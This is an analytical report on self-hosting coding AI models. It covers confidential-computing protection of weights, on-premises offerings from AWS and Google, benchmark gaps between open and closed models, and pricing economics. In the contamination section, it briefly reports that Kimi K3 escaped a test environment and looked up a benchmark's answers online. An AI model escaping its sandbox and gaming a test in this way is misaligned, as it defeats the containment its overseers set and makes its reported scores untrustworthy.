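The same method can hide the customer's code from the vendor when the vendor owns the machine. The customer's gateway requests an attestation report before it sends a prompt, and encrypts the prompt so that only the approved software can read it. This would remove the main weakness of hybrid deployment, which is that snippets of code pass through the vendor's machines in readable form.

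A matching hash shows only that the approved software hasn't changed, so the customer also has to know what that software does. The vendor can publish the source code, so that outsiders can build the program and check that they get the same hash, or it can let an auditor inspect the code. Either way, the vendor can keep the weights secret.

### How much slower protected inference is

Most of the slowdown comes from moving data. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that in confidential mode, all incoming and outgoing data needs extra copies between protected and unprotected memory. In its tests of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on an NVIDIA H200, the attestation system added no slowdown beyond that of confidential mode itself. The slowdown shrank as batches and prompts grew.

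Published measurements of how much confidential computing slows inference differ widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that throughput, the work done per second, fell by 4% to 8% on an H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) instead measured response times with requests arriving at a fixed rate, and found that they rose by about 21% for Mistral-7B and by 27% to 30% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

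*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) suggests that much of the penalty is avoidable. It compares the same workloads on one B200 machine with protection on and off. Protection reduced throughput by 1% to 3% with carefully configured software, but by 30% to 40% with standard inference software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they probably have a commercial interest in the low figure, though they also published the high one. Protection didn't reduce the GPU's usable memory, so a model that fits without it still fits.

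Asad and Grunseid trace the slowdown to two causes. Each operation that the processor requests from the GPU adds a fixed delay, which large batches spread over many users. When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them also takes time. A completion model usually fits on one GPU and avoids the second delay, but its small batches spread the first over fewer users.

Completion also has little time to spare, since JetBrains' cloud typically took 400 milliseconds to process a request to Mellum. An increase of 21% to 30% would bring that to between 484 and 520 milliseconds, close to or over the half-second target. An agent can tolerate such a delay, but its operator pays for the lost throughput. The four B200s in the earlier agent example cost $11,680 a month. The same amount of work would cost about $120 to $360 more per month with careful configuration, and $5,000 to $7,800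 more with standard software.

CPUs can also protect a model without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters this way and found that it can be cheaper or more secure than using a protected GPU. This approach is unlikely to suit code completion, because even Mellum is too slow on an ordinary CPU.

### When the customer owns the machine

In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses physical access to a server to defeat some of these protections. It works on recent Intel and AMD server processors and also undermines attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs. The researchers' equipment cost less than $1,000. Intel and AMD replied that they do not design the products to stop physical attacks of this kind. NVIDIA said that physical security at the site reduces the risk.

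Those replies are reasonable for a public cloud, where guards keep strangers away from the machines and the customer wants protection from other customers and remote administrators. They are much less reassuring to a vendor that ships its weights to a customer's building, because the customer controls the guards and cameras and can keep the machine for years. If an attacker defeats attestation even once, the key server may release the key to someone who can read the weights.

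Confidential computing still makes it much harder for a remote intruder or a careless employee, like the one behind the Miqu leak, to copy readable weights, and most banks have no wish to attack their own servers. It is not enough against a foreign intelligence service or a determined rival with access to the machine, so a vendor worried about them also needs control of the site.

### Closed models in the customer's cloud account

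A vendor can give its weights to a few cloud companies instead of shipping them to customers. On Amazon Bedrock, for example, the customer calls Claude from its own cloud account. The customer's administrators keep the logs and decide which employees may use the model, and traffic can travel over a private network link. But Amazon runs the model in accounts it controls, so the customer never has access to the weights.

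Almost any company can buy this, and the choice of models has grown. OpenAI (2026) offers its frontier models and its coding agent, Codex, through Bedrock, and announced in October 2026 that both were coming to Google Cloud. But customers still have to send their code off-site, so this doesn't help a company whose rules require the model to run on-site.

### Sealed appliances from Google and Amazon

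For those companies, a vendor can install a sealed appliance, one or more machines that run in the customer's building but give the customer no access to the weights. Google announced in April 2025 that it would offer Gemini this way on Google Distributed Cloud, its cloud systems for customers' own sites. Shirodkar writes in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on premises* that the hardware uses NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing, and that customers can buy it from Google or other suppliers.

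The air-gapped version went on general sale that August, while the connected version was still in preview, as SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* now presents Gemini as a ready-made option on the connected version too, which runs on hardware that Google manages inside the customer's network. Other companies can also sell the service. StorageNewsletter's *Cirrascale Expands Model Offerings to Include Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud* describes Cirrascale's April 2026 offer to businesses and public bodies, in both connected and air-gapped forms.

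A customer can have Google operate the air-gapped system or run it without Google. Under Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, a customer that runs it without Google has to download the new versions Google supplies. Security then depends most on the technical protection, because Google's staff may not be there to notice tampering.

Anthropic's Claude first became available on customers' premises on 2 December 2026, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026). It runs in AWS AI Factories, clusters of GPUs or Amazon's own Trainium chips that Amazon Web Services (AWS) installs in a customer's data centre. The customer supplies the space and power. Developers call Claude through Bedrock as they would in the cloud, and the prompts and answers stay in the data centre.

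Amazon's main technical safeguard is Nitro v7, the latest version of the hardware and firmware that isolate workloads on its servers. AWS says the Nitro system gives its staff no way to log in to the host machines or read a workload's memory. This hides the customer's code from Amazon, and Amazon promises that Anthropic cannot see it either. Amazon says Nitro v7 is also one reason Anthropic allowed Claude to run on customers' premises (Сизов, 2026, *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*).

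Amazon says it meets Anthropic's security requirements, but the public descriptions explain the protection of customers' data much better than that of the weights. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude on-premises*, found no statement of who owns or holds the weights, and no independent audit of the promise that operators have no access. Only AWS staff may operate an AI Factory, so the customer has no ordinary administrator access that it could use to copy a model. However, the customer controls the building where those staff work. KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises* recommends that buyers agree on rules for escorting the staff and logging their access.

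Customers manage an AI Factory through an ordinary AWS region, so it is not air-gapped, although prompts and answers need not go through that region. Cornelißen found no description of a fully offline mode. The connection may help explain how Anthropic can offer its Fable models in AI Factories, though only in some countries. Amazon already runs the monitoring for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on Bedrock, and a similar arrangement could work in an AI Factory.

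The legal position is less clear. Amazon and Anthropic are American companies subject to the CLOUD Act, so a US court might order Amazon to hand over data that Amazon says it has no technical means of reading. Cornelißen notes that neither company addressed this possibility in its announcement.

### OpenAI at Los Alamos

A vendor can also ship weights to a site that already guards state secrets. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, as Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported. Microsoft helped deploy it. Researchers at two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, were to share the machine, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US national laboratories*.

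The Venado supercomputer moved to a classified network in 2025, and by 28 August it was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Models have improved a lot since then, but a site on a classified network gets a newer one only when the vendor delivers it.

Much of the protection here probably comes from the site, where staff need security clearances, guards control the building, and anyone who removed the weights would risk prison. Few companies can offer anything similar. The deployment shows that OpenAI will let a frontier model run at a trusted customer's site, but it provides little evidence about the market for coding tools because the laboratory also uses the model for national security research.

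### What an ordinary company can buy

| Arrangement | Who operates it | Outside connection | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model in a cloud account | The cloud provider | Required | Almost any company |
| AWS AI Factory | AWS | To an AWS region, for management | Large organisations with data-centre space |
| Gemini, connected | Google manages the hardware | To Google | Businesses and public bodies |
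| Gemini, air-gapped | Google or the customer | None | Businesses and public bodies |
| OpenAI at Los Alamos | The laboratory | Classified network | US weapons laboratories |

Anthropic's and Google's models are therefore now on sale to companies that want to run them in their own buildings. OpenAI's are too, but AWS's AI Factories page lists them alongside Claude without saying which models they are. This matters because OpenAI also publishes some open-weight models, which a company can run without Amazon. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) describes the models on offer as proprietary, but a buyer should ask for a list.

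AWS assesses each customer's needs with them before setting a price, and does not publish a minimum. Installation takes about three to six months once the data centre is ready. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, reports that customers can choose from Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and use Claude Code. Wheatley describes the Turkish bank Akbank as already using the service, but Amazon says only that Akbank is among the organisations "looking to" do so. The service was three days old on 5 December, so nobody outside these companies has had time to test it properly.

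Google's product may suit smaller customers better because Google Distributed Cloud can start with a single server, though Gemini may need more. A company would also have to check that its coding harness works with the local version of Gemini.

These products target agents and general office work. The Claude applications that Wheatley lists are Claude Code, the ordinary chatbot and a tool for office tasks, none of which suggests code as the user types. A company that wants only inline completion would be buying a far larger model and far more hardware than it needs.

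Anthropic also has a product with a confusingly similar name. *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) introduced a private beta of "self-hosted" agents, which run in the customer's cloud account or building. The customer hosts the agents' harness and chooses a model for it, so buying this product does not by itself bring Claude on-premises.

### When protection is worth its price

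A vendor can compare the cost of protection with the leaks it should prevent. In the earlier example, 50 customers each had a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, which made the chance of at least one leak 39.5%. If confidential computing cut each customer's chance to 0.2%, which is a guess, the chance of at least one leak would fall to 9.5%. Employing four engineers to maintain the system, at $16,000 a month each, would cost $768,000 a year. The system would then pay for itself only if a leak would cost the vendor more than about $2.6 million.

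A frontier model easily passes that test, but most completion models probably don't. JetBrains and Microsoft already let customers download Mellum and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash in readable form. A vendor with a small model of that kind would do better to rely on a contract and have its engineers spend their time improving the product.

The calculation treats leaks as independent, but a flaw in the chips or the approved software could put every customer's copy at risk at once. The vendor can then set its key server to withhold keys from vulnerable machines until their owners update them. Confidential computing also does not prevent distillation, because the model still has to answer the customer's prompts.

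Key management is hardest on an air-gapped network, where the server cannot request a key from the vendor. The vendor can install a key server on the customer's network, but that server won't have information about newly discovered flaws until someone brings in an update. Alternatively, staff can carry the attestation report out and the key back in. If they have to do this after every restart, a power cut at night could leave developers without completions the next morning.

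The vendor could also issue keys that last for 90 days. If researchers found a flaw the day after a customer received a key, the vendor might have to wait 89 days before it could force an update. The machine would also need a clock that the customer couldn't turn back. Expiring keys let the vendor end the service when a contract runs out, but the model also stops working if the vendor goes out of business or loses permission to supply it. A customer that can't accept that risk needs a model whose weights it can keep.

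## How close open-weight coding models come to closed ones

A customer that wants its own copy of a model's weights usually has to choose an open-weight model, which may perform worse than a closed one. The gap is probably small for code completion, though there is little public evidence. For agents, it ranges from zero to more than 50 points out of 100, depending on the test, and the open models that come closest need more hardware than many companies can afford.

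### Four ways to score a completion

Suppose a developer has typed `from sym` and needs `py import isprime`, as in the first example. A model suggests `py import isprime, factorint`, which also imports a function the file doesn't use. The score for this suggestion depends on which of the common measures is used.

| Measure | What it counts | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Whether the suggestion is identical to the original code | Fail |
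| Tests passed | Whether the finished program works | Pass, since the extra import does no harm |
| Acceptance rate | The share of displayed suggestions that developers accept | Accepted, if the developer presses the key |
| Characters kept | How much of the suggested text survives later editing | 17 of 28 characters (61%), if the developer deletes the extra import |

Exact match is the easiest way to score completions, because a researcher can hide lines in any repository and never has to run the code, but it penalises working code that differs from the original. Running tests avoids this problem, and Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, credit HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten problems, with making that method the standard. But someone has to write the tests, so the problems tend to be short and self-contained.

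Neither method shows whether the suggestion arrived in time or whether the developer wanted one. Live use shows both, but a vendor can raise its acceptance rate by hiding doubtful suggestions, as JetBrains' filter did. The total number of characters kept per developer is harder to inflate, because it falls when the vendor hides useful suggestions.

### Completion models

Few published tests compare current open and closed completion models. Alizadeh and colleagues tested only open-weight models. GitHub compared its closed completion model with one of OpenAI's small models, and JetBrains compared Mellum with its own smaller local models. A company can't tell from these tests how much more code its developers would keep with Copilot than with a self-hosted Mellum.

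The gap is likely to be small. JetBrains sells a service built on Mellum and also publishes Mellum's weights, so the open model can't be far from what some paying customers get. The half-second limit also stops closed vendors from using their largest models for completion. GitHub's main advantage is probably data, since it can train on the suggestions its individual users accept or change.

A small gap is also hard to detect. JetBrains' live tests of its filter were too small to confirm a fall of at least 10% in the share of code written by completion. A company with 100 developers would probably miss a difference of that size in a short trial.

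### What the agent tests ask for

Deng and colleagues built SWE-Bench Pro from the histories of real software projects, using changes that fixed a problem or added a feature. The agent gets the code as it stood before the change, a description of the problem and a list of requirements, and has to write the change. It passes if the tests for the new behaviour succeed and the tests for everything else still do. The researchers left out trivial edits, and the average reference solution changes 107 lines across four files.

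The 1,865 problems are divided into a public set of 731, a secret set of 858 for detecting models tuned to the public set, and 276 problems from start-ups' private code. The start-up problems are the closest to a self-hosting company's own work. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% of the public problems but only 9.1% of the start-up problems, and GPT-5's score fell from 41.8% to 15.7%. The start-up problems may be harder, and these models are now old, but a buyer shouldn't expect a model to do as well on private code as it does on the public problems.

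Terminal-Bench gives the agent a command line inside a container. Version 2.0 had 89 handmade tasks, including compiling code, training models and repairing broken systems, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). A test program checks the result, so the agent can use any method. With 89 tasks, a one-point lead means about one more task solved. *TerminalWorld* (2026) criticizes such tests because their tasks often differ from developers' routine work.

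### The scores in July 2026

The table uses figures from Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026), which compares the model with open and closed rivals. DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve, consists of longer tasks that are hard to solve partially.

| Model | Weights | Parameters | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Undisclosed | 88.8% | 73.0% |
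| Kimi K3 | Open | 2.8 trillion | 88.3% | 69.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | Undisclosed | 88.0% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | Undisclosed | 84.6% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Closed | Undisclosed | 80.4% | 54.0% |
| Laguna S 2.1 | Open | 118 billion | 70.2% | 40.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max | Open | 1.6 trillion | 64.0% | 9.0% |
| Laguna XS 2.1 | Open | 33 billion | 33.4% | 0.3% |

Kimi K3 matched the best closed models on Terminal-Bench, while Laguna S 2.1 was 18.6 points behind the leader. The Next Web's *Poolside releases Laguna S 2.1, the open-weight coding model* put Laguna's gap at roughly 10 to 15 points, which is accurate for Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 but too small for the top models. On the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, Fable 5 solved 80.3% of tasks and Laguna solved 59.4%.

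The gap between two models can depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek's model was 6 points behind Laguna on Terminal-Bench and 31 behind on DeepSWE. Poolside attributes this to scores on older tests bunching together near the top, even when the models behave very differently.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral Large 4 and Ergo

Three stronger open-weight models arrived in the autumn. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 much further and released the weights of the result, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. That version of the test is far harder than the one Poolside used, and the original K3 scored only 21% on it. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro came second only to Opus 5.5 on a more general index from the testing firm Artificial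 Analysis. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 five days after Moonshot released the weights.

Mistral called its trillion-parameter Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding when it released the weights in late October, citing a score of 41% on the same test. It compared Large 4 with Kimi K3, not K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out a few days later. Mistral also published blind comparisons in which graders preferred Large 4's code to Kimi K3's 64% of the time, but to Opus 5.5's 22% of the time.

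Amazon (2026) compared all of these models when it released its open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December. It ran most of the tests itself and took the other scores from independent leaderboards. Amazon wrote the two private tests and keeps their tasks out of Ergo's training data. The tasks in AI SWE come from Amazon's businesses.

| Model | AI SWE (private) | Ultra Long Horizon (private) | DeepSWE | FrontierSWE v2 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
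|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 85.3 | 60.1 | 71.3 | 62.3 | 65.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 80.8 | 44.9 | 71.2 | 65.5 | 58.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | 78.7 | 72.6 | 75.2 | 69.9 | 65.2 |
| Ergo (open) | 65.4 | 20.5 | 74.2 | 31.5 | 46.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 58.6 | 13.1 | 77.9 | 29.3 | 63.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 (open) | 39.4 | 7.5 | 59.1 | 15.8 | 30.1 |

Open models have caught up on DeepSWE, where K3.1 Pro and Ergo both beat Opus 5.5, but not on AI SWE, where Opus 5.5 leads Ergo by 20 points, and by 40 on the longest tasks. DeepSWE separated strong models well in July, but by December, like older tests, it no longer did, and the top five models in this table were within seven points of each other.

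Ergo's lead over K3.1 Pro on AI SWE deserves some caution, because Amazon may have trained Ergo on similar tasks even if it kept the exact ones out of training. Opus 5.5's lead is more convincing, since Amazon had little reason to exaggerate it in an advertisement for Ergo.

Ergo's strongest selling point is price. It averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per AI SWE task, slightly less than K3.1 Pro's cost, and the newsletter The Rundown AI put its cost at a tenth of Opus 5.5's. These are presumably hosted prices, so a company that leaves its own server half idle would pay more per task.

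### The lag in months

Researchers often measure the gap in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. The scores come from an Artificial Analysis index designed to compare models over several years.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on this index, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights. The lag grows each day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days. Ergo scored 323 and was 177 days behind Claude Fable 5. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

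Other estimates measure the gap differently. The website *How far behind is open-source AI?* also looks for the earliest closed model with the same score, but on Artificial Analysis's main index. The research institute Epoch AI averages the gap since January 2026 on its own index. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, measures how long open models took to overtake the first closed models that were reliable as agents. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates public tests from private ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the research organisation METR on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a person.

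| Estimate | Lag |
|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | 3 months for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 6 for Ergo |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | 3.4 months for GLM-5.2; 2.2 to 9.8 for other leading open models |
| Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, 6 to pass GPT-5.2 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

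Mozilla's figure shows how a difference in ability becomes a number of months:

lag = doubling time × log₂(closed task length ÷ open task length)

The task length that closed models can handle doubles about every 5.5 months and, at any given time, is 1.74 times the length that open models can handle. Open models therefore lag by 5.5 × log₂(1.74), or about 4.4 months. If the best closed model can handle a 12-hour task, the best open one can handle a task of about seven hours.

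The estimated lag also depends on which closed model is considered equal to the open one. A commenter on the LessWrong post calculated that DeepSeek V4-Pro, from April 2026, would be five months behind if matched with Claude Opus 4.5, but eight or nine months behind if matched with Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro.

A self-hosting company's lag is longer than any of these figures, because the company can't replace its model every week. Suppose a model is 64 days behind closed models when it is released. The company takes 60 days to test and install it, then uses it for 180 days. The model is 124 days behind when developers start using it and 304 days behind when they stop, for an average of about seven months.

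### The best model a company can afford to host

The open models closest to the frontier are huge. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, Hugging Face) and Ergo has 1.1 trillion (Caixin, *亚马逊发布1.1万亿参数开源模型 称比Kimi K3更有性价比*, 2026). The table's estimates of the hardware they need are based on Peng and colleagues' installation of GLM-5.2, which put about 116 GB of weights on each B200.

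| Model | Weights at 4 bits, by the formula | B200 GPUs | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1,400 GB | About 12 | 77.9 |
| Ergo | 550 GB | About 5 | 74.2 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 500 GB | About 5 | 59.1 |
| Laguna S 2.1 | 59 GB | 1 | 40.4 |
| Laguna XS 2.1 | 17 GB | 1 | 0.3 |

The first three scores come from Amazon and the last two from Poolside. The two companies' figures for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 agree to within about two points, so the comparison should be roughly right.

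At $4 per GPU-hour, the dozen GPUs needed for K3.1 Pro would cost about $35,000 a month, not counting spare capacity. A company with a single GPU has to accept a much wider gap. The earliest closed model to beat Laguna S 2.1 on Poolside's DeepSWE list is GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released on 5 March. By Raschka's method, Laguna was at least four and a half months behind when it came out in July, and at least nine months behind by December.

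But small models are improving quickly. In Amazon's tests, another open-weight model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 67.3 on DeepSWE and 51.3 on AI SWE, ahead of the trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 on both. Inkling 2 Small's predecessor had 276 billion parameters. If the new version is about the same size, its 4-bit weights would need about 138 GB of memory, which one or two B200s could hold.

### Harnesses and repeated attempts

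An agent's score depends on both the model and its harness. *SWE-rebench* (2025) lists ways in which developers raise scores on the original SWE-bench without changing the model, such as elaborate prompts, retries, and choosing the best of several answers. If a model solves a task on 40% of attempts, and the harness makes three independent attempts and always recognises a success, the score rises to 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. Poolside and Amazon report the success rate of a single attempt in most of their figures, which avoids the increase from repeated attempts.

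The choice of harness still matters. Poolside trained its Laguna models in its own harness, says they perform best there, and used it for the published tests, so a customer that runs Laguna in IBM's Bob or another harness may get worse results. Poolside also repaired some faulty test environments, while using each rival's highest published score from any source.

Differences in set-up may also explain why Mistral reported 41% for Large 4 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 while Amazon measured 30.1%. Moonshot's figure for K3.1 Pro was only 2.4 points above Amazon's.

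### Contamination

A model may have seen a public test's answers during training. Deng and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing public projects under licences that discourage commercial use of the code as training data, but model developers can collect the code anyway. Cloutier and colleagues point out that developers can also create practice tasks that closely resemble a public test. Cloutier's team preferred Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 scored higher on the team's own tests.

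Some agents look up the answers during the test. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and found a benchmark's answers online.

The longer lag on private tests is consistent with contamination inflating open models' scores, but Amazon's results suggest that contamination is only part of the explanation. FrontierSWE v2 is public, yet the open models scored less than half as much on it as the leading closed models. GPT-5.5, a closed model, also dropped from 69.2 on DeepSWE to 55.3 on AI SWE. The newest closed models may be much better at long, difficult tasks.

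### Closed models that customers can't use

Lags are measured from the day a closed model goes on sale, but its developer has usually had it for months by then. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate that about 114 days passed between the end of Claude Mythos's training and the release of Fable. A lag of three months between public releases could mean a lead of six months or more inside the laboratories. That matters to anyone judging how far ahead Anthropic is, but less to a bank choosing a coding agent, because the bank can't buy an unreleased model.

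Safeguards can also lower a model's scores. Mozilla notes that Fable 5's and GPT-5.6 Sol's scores include fallbacks, so another model may answer some of the prompts. The scores may understate what the main model can do, but they are closer to what customers get.

### Limits on Chinese models

Some buyers refuse Chinese models, which have led the open-weight field for more than a year. According to The Next Web, Poolside presented Laguna S 2.1 as an alternative that Western companies and governments could run without sending data to a foreign provider. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because a company that runs a Chinese model such as Moonshot's Kimi on its own machines doesn't send data to Moonshot either.

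Self-hosting leaves other concerns. Tests may miss behaviour that a developer trained into the weights, and one of the loading methods on K3.1 Pro's Hugging Face page runs code supplied with the model. Moonshot also uses its own licence for the model, which a company's lawyers would have to read. Constantin reported that the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and a defence contractor may not want to explain to its main customer why it depends on Moonshot.

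Western developers compete for these buyers. Mistral advertises that it trained Large 4 from scratch on European infrastructure. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was also pitching the model to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. IBM's Bob supports only Nvidia's and Poolside's open-weight models on customers' own machines.

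In July, the best non-Chinese open model on Poolside's Terminal-Bench list was Poolside's own Laguna, 18 points behind Kimi K3. Companies that avoid Chinese models now have a much better option in Ergo, which comes within four points of K3.1 Pro on DeepSWE, beats it on Amazon's private tests and needs less than half the hardware. However, Ergo still trails K3.1 Pro by 17 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

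## Whether a closed model protects a vendor's profits

A buyer who sees two models as interchangeable buys the cheaper one. If enough buyers do this, sellers undercut each other until prices barely cover the cost of running the models. Keeping the weights secret then earns the vendor nothing, because nobody needs that particular model. This is the commodity argument, and its best-known version came from an engineer at Google.

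### The 2023 Google memo

In early April 2023, Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated an internal document titled "We have no moat. And neither does OpenAI", as Fortune (2023) reported. An anonymous person shared it on a public Discord server. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it for SemiAnalysis as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, adding that they disagreed with it.

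Sernau wrote a month after Meta's LLaMA weights leaked. Hobbyists were already adapting LLaMA for about $100 with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that trains a small set of extra numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. More than half the time, users in a Berkeley test preferred Koala, a free model, to ChatGPT or had no preference. Sernau concluded that free models were catching up quickly and that Google should publish some small models of its own.

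| Sernau's forecast | By December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Customers won't pay for a restricted model once a free one is about as good | Customers paid Anthropic $17 billion in one quarter, but free models were rarely as good at hard tasks |
| Small models that developers can improve quickly will overtake giant ones | The strongest open-weight models have more than a trillion parameters |
| Developers will build on existing models instead of training new ones from scratch | Cursor and Cognition build on existing models, while Poolside and Mistral train from scratch |
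| Open models will eclipse OpenAI's unless it changes its approach | They trail the best closed models by three months or more on most estimates |
| Companies can't keep their methods secret for long | Several companies have reached similar abilities without each other's weights |

Sernau's forecast about customers applied only if the free model was about as good as the closed one. That has seldom been true for difficult agent work, so Anthropic's sales don't refute him. His largest mistake was about model size, because the tests he cited compared answers in short chats, where a small model could seem as good as a large one. Differences are much easier to see when models work on a repository for hours, and large models have done far better at such work.

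He was closer to right about secrecy. Google's researchers kept leaving for other companies and took their knowledge with them, so rivals could learn its methods without stealing files. The commodity argument requires only that a rival build a model customers like as much, not that it copy anyone's weights.

### How low prices can go

Anyone with enough GPUs can sell access to an open-weight model. If one host charges $3 for tokens that cost $1 to produce, another can charge $2, and the price keeps falling until it is close to the cost of the GPUs and staff. The hosts don't have to recover the cost of training, which the developer has already paid. When Peng and colleagues ran their comparison, hosts charged $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, while Anthropic charged $25 for Claude Opus 4.8.

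Some developers use the licence to keep part of this income. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires a hosting business to make a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue passes $20 million, according to Air Street Press' *Poolside's Laguna S 2.1*, an article from a venture-capital firm. A product with more than 100 million monthly users must also display the Kimi K3 name. Poolside's licence for Laguna S 2.1 has no such conditions, so hosts can compete freely on price.

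A closed vendor has to charge enough to pay for training as well. It can do so only if customers get something worth the higher price.

### When a better model is worth its price

A company that uses a model pays for its failures as well as its tokens:

full cost of a task = price + chance of failure × cost of a failure

Suppose a closed model costs $1 per attempt and completes 85% of tasks, while an open one costs 10 cents and completes 65%. The success rates are close to those of Claude Opus 5.5 and Ergo on Amazon's private AI SWE test, but the prices are only illustrative. If each failure costs *F*, the average cost per task, including failures, is $1.00 + 0.15*F* for the closed model and $0.10 + 0.35*F* for the open one. These are equal when *F* = $4.50, so the closed model is the better buy if a failure costs more than that.

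For any two models, the break-even cost of a failure is the difference in price divided by the difference in success rate. The engineer in the earlier examples costs $16,000 for a 160-hour month, or $100 an hour, so dividing the break-even cost by $100 converts it to hours of the engineer's work.

| Comparison | Cheaper model | Dearer model | Gap in success | Break-even cost of a failure | Engineer's time |
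|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | $0.10 | $1.00 | 20 points | $4.50 | 2.7 minutes |
| Completion, large gap | 0.04 cents | 0.4 cents | 20 points | 1.9 cents | 0.7 seconds |
| Completion, small gap | 0.04 cents | 0.4 cents | 2 points | 19 cents | 7 seconds |
| Ergo and Opus 5.5 on AI SWE | $1.41 | About $14 | 20 points | About $64 | 38 minutes |

The lower completion price is the earlier estimate for an 8-billion-parameter model processing a full prompt, and the higher one is ten times that. The price for Opus 5.5 is based on The Rundown AI's report that Ergo costs a tenth as much.

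A developer probably loses a second or two reading and dismissing a bad one-line suggestion, so a closed completion model would be worth ten times the price if it were 20 points better. But the half-second limit probably keeps the gap much smaller. With a gap of 2 points, a bad suggestion would have to waste about seven seconds to justify that price. If the more expensive model also keeps a developer waiting another fifth of a second, the lost time costs 0.6 cents, which is more than the price of the suggestion. A vendor of completion models therefore can't charge much extra for a closed one.

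An agent's failure can cost far more. If an engineer spends an hour reviewing an agent's change before finding that it doesn't work, the failure costs at least $100, and Opus 5.5 is worth its price. If the company finds the fault only after releasing the software, it may cost thousands of dollars. But if an automated test rejects the change within a minute and nobody has to look at it, Ergo is the better buy.

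The same formula gives the most a closed vendor can charge. If each failure costs $100 and the closed model has a 20-point lead, customers should be willing to pay up to $20 more per task than for the open model. With a 5-point lead, that falls to $5. Competition from other closed vendors can lower the price further. GPT-6 Astra came within 5 points of Opus 5.5 on AI SWE, so OpenAI limits what Anthropic can charge even though both companies keep their weights secret.

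A company can give every task to the open model first and pass only the failures to the closed one. In the example with 85% and 65% success rates, each task then costs 10 cents plus a 35% chance of paying another dollar, or 45 cents on average. If the closed model can do everything the open one can, the company still completes 85% of its tasks. This costs less than using the closed model for every task, as long as noticing each of the open model's failures costs less than $1.57, or about a minute of the engineer's time.

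In this arrangement, the closed vendor keeps its price but loses 65% of its sales. It keeps more of its sales where failures are hard to notice, as they are in most code changes that lack good tests.

### Products built on open-weight models

Some companies that used to depend on closed models now use open ones too. GitHub offers the open model Kimi K2.7 Code in Copilot alongside Claude, GPT and Gemini, and customers can switch between them without changing editors or signing a new contract. GitHub doesn't publish how much customers use each model, so Kimi's inclusion shows only that GitHub expects some of them to find it good enough.

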